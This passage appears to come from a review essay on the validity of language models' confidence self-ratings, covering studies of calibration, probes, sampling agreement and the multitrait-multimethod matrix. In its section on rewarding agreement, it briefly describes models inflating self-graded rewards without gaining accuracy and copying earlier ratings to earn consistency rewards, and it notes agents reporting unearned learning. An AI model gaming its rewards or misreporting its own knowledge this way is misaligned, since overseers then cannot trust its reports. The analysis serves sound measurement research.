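In the best direct test of whether consistent ratings are valid, models rated patients rather than themselves. Baihan Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had 11 open models read transcripts of 189 interviews and fill in an eight-item depression questionnaire on each participant's behalf. Lin varied the wording of the request, the answer format, the part of the transcript the model saw and the scoring method. Each combination of model and settings counted as one rater, for a total of 880.

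The participants had filled in the same questionnaire themselves, and Lin measured how well each rater separated those who scored at least 10 out of 24 from those who scored lower. The raters' AUROC ranged from 0.34, which is worse than chance, to 0.88. Lin could therefore test whether more consistent raters were also more accurate. The table shows the rank correlations between AUROC and three kinds of consistency, for the 660 raters that scored the eight symptoms separately and for a later set of 86 interviews.

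| Kind of consistency | All raters | Within one model (median) | All raters, new interviews | Within one model, new interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the eight symptoms (internal consistency) | 0.02 | 0.51 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| Across rewordings of the request | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Across repeated runs | 0.76 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Internal consistency was high, with a median of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, but it was unrelated to validity across raters. Before the analysis, Lin had predicted a correlation below 0.30. Lin suggests that a model can form one overall impression of a participant and rate all eight symptoms to match it, whether or not the impression is right. Campbell and Fiske discussed the same problem in ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality.

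The result for repeated runs seems to favour the view that steadier ratings are better, but the formula matters:

agreement across runs = variance between patients / (variance between patients + average sampling variance)

This is the same ratio as the intraclass correlation, so a rater that gave every patient nearly the same score could do badly on it even if its repeated ratings hardly varied. The correlation of 0.76 is therefore evidence in favor of a high ratio of variance between items to variance within them, but not of low repeat variance alone.

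The ceiling that reliability sets on validity does not fully explain the correlation either. Lin calculated each rater's scores from the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, not from sampled answers, so random sampling error could not have lowered the AUROC directly. More likely, models that can distinguish the patients also tend to assign more concentrated probabilities, though the study doesn't test this.

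Agreement across rewordings was less useful for choosing a good rater than its correlation suggests. Before analysing the new interviews, Lin specified a rule that picked the version of each model whose scores changed least when the request was reworded. The chosen version beat the model's median version in 9 of 11 cases, but the versions used to compute that median included some with cruder scoring. Against a neutral default, which used the questionnaire's own wording and asked for answers as digits, the chosen version won only 5 of 11 comparisons, and its average AUROC was 0.004 lower. Sensitivity to wording can therefore be a warning sign of a bad rater, but the most stable version was no better than the default.

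Steady raters can also disagree with each other. Differences between participants explained 10.5% of the variance in the summed symptom scores, while the choice of model explained 30.0%. When the answer letters were reversed, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of participants that a model flagged as depressed changed by a median of 21 percentage points. Two raters that each had an AUROC of at least 0.70 made opposite decisions about the same participant 40% of the time on average.

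These results may not carry over fully to self-ratings. A model that rates a patient works from a transcript, whereas a self-rating concerns the model's own answer. The participants' questionnaires were also not clinical diagnoses, and Lin used models of at most 21 billion parameters and didn't let them reason before answering. But the study makes it hard to defend any single general claim about consistency, because two measures that psychologists would both call reliability had completely different relationships with validity across the same raters.

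### Answers that repeat and are wrong

A model's answers can be steady, just as its ratings can. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compares confidence ratings with the steadiness of answers on 100 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered every question with a confidence rating, then answered it three more times. Sampling agreement was the share of the three new answers that matched the original.

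The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Sampling agreement did much worse, at 0.765 and 0.790. Part of that gap may come from using only three repeats, since agreement can then take only four values and many questions tie. But in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three new answers repeated the original mistake. More repeats would help catch these errors only if the model sometimes gave a different answer.

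With so few errors, the shares are very uncertain. The 95% interval for four out of nine runs from about 19% to 73%, and for two out of eight from about 7% to 59%. The AUROC values also depend on how the answers were marked. The researchers checked every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Claude's 12 were correct. They also dropped one disputed question. They don't describe checking the answers marked right. If some of those were wrong and the models were confident about them, the reported AUROC would be too high.

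The same experiment shows that ratings can be useful without being perfectly steady. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked again whether it was correct, using two equivalent prompts. Ratings moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average, and the ratings for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%, so a user with a fixed threshold would have noticed the changes. Yet the ratings still put most right answers above most wrong ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.909 for the rewordings where it was reported.

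### Confidence before, during and after a task

If steadier or higher ratings came from better self-knowledge, they should predict success better once a model has seen the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution.

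| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the task | AUROC before the task | AUROC after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models were far too confident, and there was no sign that seeing the solution helped them tell successes from failures. Each model's AUROC was lower afterwards, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that it fell (for Claude, 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after). Gemini's estimates before the task averaged 99%, which left almost no room for them to vary between tasks.

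Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, which brought it closer to the true success rate and reduced the calibration error from 0.31 to 0.21. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude had become more doubtful about nearly every task, including those it was about to complete. Large changes in confidence can therefore be no more useful than steady confidence for predicting which tasks a model will complete.

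Agreement between models was misleading too. Before the tasks, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In another version of the post-task review, the researchers told the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The models then agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

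When the models were told to look for bugs, GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so its AUROC didn't improve. Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points for failures and 8 points for successes, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

A separate agent gave the estimates, so these results apply to ratings based only on the code and the solution. An agent rating its own attempt would also have a record of how the work went, and might do better.

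### Software that reads higher ratings as learning

Some software already treats changes in self-ratings as a measure of learning. Empirica, a tool for AI coding agents, has an agent rate itself before and after a task on 13 scales, including "know", which stands for knowledge of the subject. The documentation for an early version gives an example in which "know" rises from 0.6 to 0.85, and labels the result "Quantified learning". The documentation for a later version shows "know" rising within each of three sessions, from 0.40 to 0.65, from 0.70 to 0.85, and from 0.82 to 0.92, under a heading about compounding learning.

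Van Assche, the tool's developer, treats the difference between the first and last ratings as learning in *Measuring What Your AI Learned*. But in *Grounded Calibration vs Self-Assessment*, Van Assche warns that an agent may anchor on its first rating and then report improvement whatever happened, because such stories usually describe improvement. Anchoring would pull the last rating towards the first and make the gain smaller, so the expectation of progress is a better explanation for an unjustified rise.

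New information can also raise a model's confidence without giving it the answer. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes questions that require a chain of three facts. After receiving one confirmed fact, Claude Sonnet confidently made up the other two, while the smaller Claude Haiku needed two confirmed facts before it confidently made up the third. If these models had rated their knowledge before and after receiving the confirmed facts, their increased confidence would have looked like an increase in knowledge.

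Later versions of Empirica compare the agent's ratings with outside evidence, including test results, records of code changes and completed goals. In one of Van Assche's examples, the agent rates its knowledge at 0.85, and the tool calculates 0.62 from the evidence. In another, the figures are 0.82 and 0.49. This is better than comparing two self-ratings, because whether a test fails doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. But the tool needs a rule to turn test results into a score for knowledge, and an agent can pass easy tests without understanding much. Some of the evidence, such as the number of findings the agent has logged, also comes from the agent itself.

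Empirica then shows the agent where its previous ratings were too high or too low. This feedback could bring average ratings closer to the evidence without helping the agent recognize its errors. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged where earlier items had come from and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Corrective feedback lowered their confidence, but their ratings were not significantly related to whether their judgements were correct. A better test of learning would be to quiz the agent on the subject before and after the work, without showing it the results, and check whether its ratings rise most on the topics where its score improves.

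### Why rewarding agreement can remove information

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that rewarding a model when its self-assessments agree with its conclusions can make the self-assessments worthless, even if the developer's aim is to make them more trustworthy. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while judging that the belief isn't justified. This conflict can contain useful information, even though it seems like a fault to correct.

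Agolli gives an example with invented numbers. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, all of which a reviewer has warned it about. Only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. The agent keeps 140 conclusions and drops the rest, while a separate process in the agent assesses whether each conclusion is justified. The conclusions it keeps divide as follows:

| Self-assessment of a kept conclusion | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Share unsound |
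|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| Rejects | 57 | 44 | 44% |

The self-assessment is a very good guide to which conclusions someone should check, but a poor guide to which ones the agent should drop, because most of those the agent rejects are sound. Agolli assumes that the effort of a check is equivalent to a fifth of a sound report's value, and that an unsound report does as much harm as a sound one does good. Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile for the 101 rejected conclusions but not for the 39 approved ones.

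Training could produce agreement in two ways, and a reward for agreement would favor neither. The agent could learn to drop everything its self-assessment rejects, which would remove 44 unsound conclusions but also 57 sound ones. Or the agent could learn to approve everything it keeps. Its self-assessment would then approve all 140 conclusions, 45 of them unsound, and no longer show which ones need checking.

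The general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose the agent either keeps or drops each conclusion, and its self-assessment of that conclusion is either approval or rejection. Someone who already knows the agent's decision can learn from the self-assessment only whether it matches that decision. If training makes the two always match, the self-assessment adds no information.

Disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 conclusions. In each, an agent keeps 140 and its self-assessment rejects all 140, so the two disagree equally often. In one group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so the self-assessment should change. In the other, only 45 are sound, so the agent should drop the conclusions it kept.

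Agolli acknowledges that no study has trained models for exactly this kind of agreement. The closest evidence comes from studies of related training, such as one Agolli cites by Africa and Ting, in which models' own grades determined their rewards. The grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

If a developer rewards a model for rating its own knowledge the same way twice, the model can earn the reward by copying its first rating, and the second rating then can't reveal a mistake in the first. A reward based on squared error avoids this problem because the model gains nothing by repeating a wrong rating.

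## Whether different measures of confidence agree

If a self-rating measures what a model knows, other measures of the same knowledge should rank the questions in a similar order. A researcher can ask for the rating in another format, count how often the model's repeated answers match, train a probe on its activations, or let it choose whether to answer when wrong answers lose points. Campbell and Fiske described such agreement as convergent evidence, and it is stronger when the methods differ more.

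Agreement between the measures would be evidence against response collapse, because if a model rates every question at 95%, its ratings can't match other measures of which questions it knows. Agreement would be weaker evidence against the difficulty view, because a question that looks hard may get a low rating, varied answers and a refusal even if none of these reflects anything specific to the model.

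### An audit of five models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) report the most direct test of agreement in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters: four assistants and a 7-billion-parameter base model, which is trained only to predict text. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, giving 30 combinations of model and question set, which the researchers call cells. Three sets required recall: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure ones, and SimpleQA, a set of short questions written to be difficult. The other three were school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and easier and harder competition mathematics (MATH).

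They measured confidence through three channels:

- **Verbal.** The model rated its confidence or decided whether to answer.
- **Sampling.** The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers measured how far the answers agreed in meaning.
- **Internal.** A probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers trained it to predict whether the ten answers would vary more than was typical for that cell. They did not train it to predict whether an answer would be right.

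The verbal channel had three formats. In the first, the model gave a whole number from 0 to 100. In the second, it picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it chose between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
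|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and choice | −0.069 |
| Label and choice | 0.247 |

All three pairs of formats failed by a wide margin. Random error alone probably doesn't explain this. Under the formula for how low reliability weakens correlations, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.126 only if the two formats had reliabilities of about 0.21 each. Random error also doesn't turn a positive correlation negative, and the 95% interval for the correlation between the number and the choice ran from −0.111 to −0.030.

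The formats failed to agree partly because the numerical ratings collapsed. Of the 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the other formats. The correlations also seem to combine all the models. If one model gives high numbers but often passes, and another gives lower numbers but rarely passes, the combined correlation can be low or negative even though the two formats agree within each model. These explanations don't make the numbers any more useful for comparisons across models.

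The choice format shows what the high numbers were worth. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and passing scores 0, a model should answer whenever its chance of being correct is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should always answer, because its expected score is 0.7 points. However, the models passed 26.8% of the time on questions they had rated 90 or higher.

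These passes don't show which response was mistaken, because a model may have a useful sense of its chances and still choose badly, as Ackerman's delegation game showed. Here, though, the passes probably reflected the models' chances better than the numbers did. On a subset of 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues examined more closely, the models were right only 28% of the time, so answering them all would have lost an average of 1.16 points per question.

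### Low calibration error with little information

To compare the three channels with correctness, Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into parts, using a method that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when accuracy differs widely between bins. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. Murphy calls the calibration term "reliability", using the word in the forecasters' sense.

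A lower Brier score is better, so a good measure has a small calibration term and high resolution. The model from the first section, which rates every answer at 80% and is right 80% of the time, scores zero on both.

The 842 questions are those in the test data with a usable score from all three channels. They come from ten of the 30 cells.

| Measure | Calibration error | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
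|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence (labels) | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Verbal confidence had the lowest calibration error but only half the resolution of sampling agreement. With an accuracy of 28.15%, the uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185, or about 0.202. This is also the highest resolution any measure could reach, so verbal confidence achieved about 16% of the maximum and sampling agreement about 31%. A researcher who compared only calibration errors would have chosen the least informative of the three. (The terms don't add up exactly to the Brier scores because ratings within one bin still differ slightly.)

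These scores do not appear to be the models' original ratings, which makes their low calibration error less impressive. Ghosh and colleagues describe the verbal scores as calibrated, and in nine of the ten cells the scores never exceeded 0.50. Researchers can recalibrate ratings by replacing each one with the model's accuracy at that rating on a separate set of questions. If a model is right 30% of the time when it says "certain", "certain" becomes 0.30. Recalibration lowers the calibration error of almost any measure, including one that contains no information, but it can't separate answers that the model gave the same label.

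The comparison probably also favours verbal confidence because the table includes only questions from cells where verbal confidence varied enough to analyse. Verbal scores were usable in only 12 of the 30 cells. The researchers excluded any cell where the model's ratings had fewer than three distinct values, which removed the base model altogether, since it almost always chose "certain" or "no idea".

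### Agreement that comes from mixing easy and hard questions

When Ghosh and colleagues pooled the test questions from different cells, the correlation between the models' original verbal ratings and the probe was 0.086. After they recalibrated the scores separately in each cell, the correlation rose to 0.83. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the models' words and activations reflect the same underlying confidence.

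Recalibration can make two measures correlate strongly even when neither contains any information about individual questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones. Recalibration turns both measures into a rating of about 80% for every easy question and about 10% for every hard one. The measures then correlate almost perfectly over all the questions, though they are uncorrelated within each set. Ghosh and colleagues say that differences in difficulty between cells explain most of the rise to 0.83.

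Differences between cells could also have inflated the resolutions in the table above. If they raised the resolution of all three measures equally, verbal confidence would have less than half of sampling agreement's resolution once that increase was removed. A fairer test of whether the measures agree is to calculate correlations within each cell, where every question comes from the same set and goes to the same model. Sampling agreement and the probe were moderately correlated within most cells.

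Counts of disagreements can also mislead. Using a threshold of 0.5 to separate high from low confidence, Ghosh and colleagues initially found 90 questions with low verbal confidence but high confidence on the other measures, and only nine with the opposite pattern. The recalibrated verbal scores hardly ever reached 0.5, so almost none could count as high. The counts therefore suggest a strong tendency to be too modest, even though the average difference between verbal confidence and sampling agreement was close to zero.

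### What the probes detected

The researchers had trained the probe to predict how much the sampled answers varied, so its moderate agreement with those answers is weaker evidence than it seems. The agreement shows that the activations contain information about how consistently a model will answer, but it doesn't give an independent estimate of whether the answer is right.

Even the information about consistency may have come from the wording of the questions. Ghosh and colleagues trained a much simpler predictor without access to the model's activations. It used a bag-of-words method, which records the words in a question but not their order, and gives more weight to rare words. If a model answers questions about capital cities more consistently than questions about film directors, such a predictor can learn this from the words "capital" and "director".

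At the earliest layer where the probe worked reliably, it did no better than the bag of words in 9 of the 11 recall cells that passed the checks. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of 0.864 on popular facts, against 0.882 for the bag of words. At its best layer, the probe beat the bag of words in each of these cells, by 0.04 to 0.13. But this was a condition for including a cell, and picking the best of 21 layers gives the probe an advantage.

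On the arithmetic problems, by contrast, the probe beat the bag of words in all four cells that passed, starting from the first layer where it worked, although its AUROC never went above 0.75. The activations there must contain something about the problem that a list of its words does not. For factual recall, the early signal fits the view that confidence follows the general difficulty of the question.

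A probe can also disagree with a model's stated confidence because the two depend on different parts of the model's activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that information about calibration and stated confidence lies along perpendicular directions in a model's activations. Stated confidence could therefore change while the information about calibration stays the same.

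### Other methods and larger models

Sampling agreement is not always the better measure. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's replies, on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case. The table shows AUROC for the smallest model and for GPT-5-mini. The verbal figures come from a single rating that the model gave after reasoning about the question. The sampling figures come from SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether five further answers support the original one.

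| Questions | Qwen3-4B, verbal | Qwen3-4B, sampling | GPT-5-mini, verbal | GPT-5-mini, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.787 | 0.724 |
| Several linked facts (HotpotQA) | 0.732 | 0.798 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.682 | 0.736 |

Sampling agreement separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did for Qwen3-4B on all three sets, but stated confidence did better for GPT-5-mini on two of them. The figures for GPT-5-mini are uncertain because it made only about 55 errors on the 500 trivia questions and about 20 on the conversations. Still, the results don't support a general rule that sampling agreement is the better measure.

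Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may word its answers in more varied ways. A program that compares answers could count two wordings of the same answer as different answers, which would be a fault in the sampling measure. Sampling agreement also fails when a model keeps repeating the same mistake, as DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did in the trivia experiment described in the previous section.

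A difference in AUROC doesn't show that two measures contain different information. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested four measures on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. On arithmetic problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% although only 65% of its answers were right, and the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.548. The probability that the model assigned to the full text of its answer had an AUROC of 0.838. Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that each measure captures a different aspect of confidence, but AUROCs would also differ between a crude measure and a precise measure of the same thing.

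A better test of whether two measures contain different information is to combine them, since together they should then do better than either alone. When Hobelsberger and colleagues combined answer probability with sampling agreement, AUROC rose by at most 0.014 over answer probability alone on three sets of questions and fell by 0.052 on the arithmetic problems. This combination therefore gives little sign that the two measures capture separate facets of confidence.

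Wang and Zhang got better results when they collected five answers with ratings, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the ratings in each group. The AUROC averaged 0.808 across the four models and three question sets in the table, compared with 0.722 for single ratings and 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT. Part of this gain may come from averaging out random error, and part from changing which answer counts as the model's final one.

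### One model on two tasks

A model's confidence ratings can also track correctness better on one task than on another. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, gave eight models several short tests. On 24 questions with numerical answers, such as the number of subway stations in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.551 with correctness, the highest of the eight. On 12 factual questions, such as who won a particular Nobel Prize, Flash rated its confidence at 100 for 11 answers and 95 for the other. The scoring program marked four of the 12 answers wrong, and Flash had rated all four at 100.

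Oliveira treats this contrast as the main finding and reports scores of 88 for the first test and 41 for the second. The two scores are not comparable, because the first is a rescaled correlation and the second is based on the Brier score, with points subtracted when a model's ratings vary too little. Oliveira also chose the thresholds for this penalty after seeing the data.

Two of the four Flash answers that the program marked wrong were correct. It rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". Flash's score before the penalties, calculated from the individual ratings, is about 67. Correcting these two marks raises it to about 83, not far below the 88 that Oliveira reports for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ratings near 100 are too high for a model that got 10 of 12 answers right, but two errors are too few to show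 whether it can recognize its mistakes.

The tests also used different scales, 1 to 10 for the numerical questions and 0 to 100 for the factual ones. The scale could explain much of the contrast, as it did for Gemma 4 31B in Kumaran's experiments. To separate the effect of the scale from that of the questions, Oliveira would have to use both scales on both sets of questions.

The pattern across the panel is more convincing than the result for Flash alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Next 80B each gave all 12 of their factual answers the same rating, but Gemini Pro's and Qwen's ratings correlated with correctness on the numerical questions, at 0.521 and 0.483. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings varied on both tests, and on the factual questions they averaged about 92 for right answers and 79 for wrong ones. A model can therefore give informative ratings on one test and constant ratings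 on another, so constant ratings on one test don't show that it lacks information about its own accuracy.

### Which measure is at fault

When two measures of confidence disagree, at least one is a poor measure of what the model knows, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Researchers often treat token probabilities as the standard for judging stated confidence, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that token probabilities can be just as unstable.

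One study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations. For each question, it kept the model's answer, stated confidence and correctness mark fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. That text was either the bare question or the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating.

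| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability in one comparison and somewhat worse in the other, even though the answers and ratings are the same in both. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better measure changed and the 95% intervals supported the change. The average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen with one prompt would not work with the other.

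Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Even two prompts that did not ask for confidence could favour different measures. The effect was much smaller when the models picked from listed options, and there the prompt never changed which measure had the higher AUROC. For a model's own answers, Kim and Kang recommend measuring the probability under the same prompt that produced them.

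Stated confidence was also unstable. When Kim and Kang gave the models two correct versions of the same trivia answer, the models rated the more standard wording 0.114 higher on average. Each measure therefore depends on things other than knowledge. Ratings depend on the wording of the answer, token probabilities depend on the prompt, and choices depend on the model's willingness to take a risk.

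When two measures of confidence disagree, checking which one better predicts correct answers can help show which is more accurate. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, sampling agreement predicted correct answers better than verbal confidence did, so errors in the verbal ratings probably explain most of the disagreement. On trivia, however, GPT-5-mini's ratings predicted correct answers better than its sampling agreement did. But a measure can also predict correctness for reasons unrelated to confidence.

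Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, had a separate model judge how much doubt other models expressed in their wording. This measure separated right from wrong answers surprisingly well for some of the smallest models. These models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge scored the resulting replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the measure seemed to detect doubt when it was detecting bad replies.

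### From small models to current ones

The audit used models from one family, none with more than 7 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply to the assistants most people use. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice questions. Larger models generally had better calibration and discrimination, though the gains levelled off. The ratings of the smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, were often close to chance. Two of the five models in the audit were about that size.

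Apart from the effect of size, Qwen3 models did better after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and better still when they reasoned at length before answering. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration and discrimination. GPT-4.1, for example, answered many questions correctly but did poorly on both when the researchers measured confidence by token probability.

Tao and colleagues also compared their three measures (token probability, numerical ratings and doubt expressed in words) by checking whether they ranked the 80 models in the same order. The rankings by AUROC agreed only weakly. A model whose numerical ratings separate its right and wrong answers well may therefore have token probabilities that separate them poorly. These correlations are across models, so they don't show whether two measures agree about which answers a particular model knows.

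The audit's finding that sampling agreement is about twice as informative as stated confidence probably doesn't hold for stronger models. It does not hold for GPT-5-mini on two of Wang and Zhang's question sets, and in the trivia experiment with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, stated confidence had a much higher AUROC than sampling agreement.

The dependence on format seems more likely to persist. Kim and Kang found the same effect of the prompt on token probabilities in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and four of Oliveira's eight models gave constant or nearly constant ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. But none of these studies repeats the audit's central test on a leading model. To do so, researchers would ask the same questions several times in each format (numbers, labels and a choice with stakes) and calculate the correlations separately for each model and set of questions.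 The repeats would show how much of any disagreement is random error, and comparing each format with the correctness of the answers would show which one to trust.

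## Whether ratings respond to the right thing

Two measures of confidence can agree because both track something other than knowledge, such as how familiar a topic sounds. Researchers therefore also need discriminant evidence and need to know how much the form of the question affects a rating.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper proposed a way to examine all of this together. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts the correlations between all the measures in one table. Suppose a model rates 50 topics for how well it knows them and for how interesting it finds them. It does each task twice, once by giving every topic a number from 0 to 100 and once by ranking all 50. The correlations across topics might be:

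| | Knowledge, number | Interest, number | Knowledge, ranking | Interest, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, number | (0.80) | | | |
| Interest, number | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Knowledge, ranking | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Interest, ranking | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for the rest:

1. Two measures of the same trait should correlate well above zero. The two knowledge measures correlate at 0.30, which is barely distinguishable from zero with only 50 topics (the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53).
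2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that differ in both trait and method. The knowledge measures pass narrowly, with 0.30 against 0.20.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. Here they fail, because the numerical ratings of knowledge and interest correlate at 0.70.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method the researcher uses. This takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation per method.

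A simple statistical model treats each numerical rating as the sum of the trait, an effect of the format and random error, all independent of each other, with the trait weighted equally in both formats. The two knowledge measures share only the trait, so their correlation of 0.30 implies that the trait accounts for 30% of the variance. The numerical ratings of knowledge and interest correlate at 0.70 because they share the format effect and whatever the two traits have in common. The correlation of 0.20 between knowledge and interest across formats reflects only what the traits have in common, so the format effect accounts for 0.70 − 0.20, or 50%. The remaining 20% is error, so the ratings are fairly reliable, but five eighths of their reliable variation comes from the format.

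A tendency to rate everything highly can't produce this effect, because adding 20 points to every rating leaves the correlations unchanged. The format effect has to differ between topics. It could arise if the model rated both properties in one conversation and based each topic's interest rating on the knowledge rating it had just given, in which case separate sessions would remove it. A model might also know more about the topics it rates as interesting, but that would raise the correlations across formats too.

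Ratings can meet all four criteria and still follow general difficulty. A researcher could detect this by adding each topic's fame as a third trait and the model's accuracy on test questions as a third method.

### Ratings of mood in eight models

The experiment closest to this design concerns affective states rather than knowledge. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes for the same states. They used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

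To make each probe, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under two contrasting instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad, and found the direction in which its activations differed. To test the probes, they steered a model's replies in opposite directions along each one. A separate model identified the reply steered to be happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state.

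Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 800 ten-turn conversations, 100 with each model. After every reply, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation, so earlier ratings were never in the context and the model could not anchor on them. They read the probe over the reply that came before the rating question, and again just before the model gave its rating. The table shows the average change in rating, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of the probe, adjusted for the turn of the conversation.

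| State | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Across all 32 combinations of model and state, the probe explained 1.0% of the variance in ratings before the question and 8.4% after it. The paper's main figures, 2.0% and 13.6%, cover only the combinations with a significant positive link. Over the ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for these states fell.

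The link is stronger after the question, but the model is already computing its rating at that point. As Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, the probe may therefore partly detect the number the model is about to write.

The rating question also changed the probe readings. Martorell and Bianchi compared readings taken with the question to readings taken at the same position when the conversation continued with the user's next message instead. The question shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. In the uninterrupted conversations, readings at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between readings with and without the rating question was 0.12.

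A question about the length of the model's last reply also shifted the readings by 3.1 standard deviations, so the shift had little to do with asking about feelings. Both questions asked for a single digit, while the user's next message led to an ordinary reply. Part of the shift may therefore come from the model preparing to write a digit rather than from a change in anything like mood.

Martorell and Bianchi steered along the probes to test whether the models use these directions when they rate themselves. The ratings changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The average change between steering down and steering up was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. They also steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions for comparison. The probe had a larger effect than any of the random directions in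 only four of eight cases.

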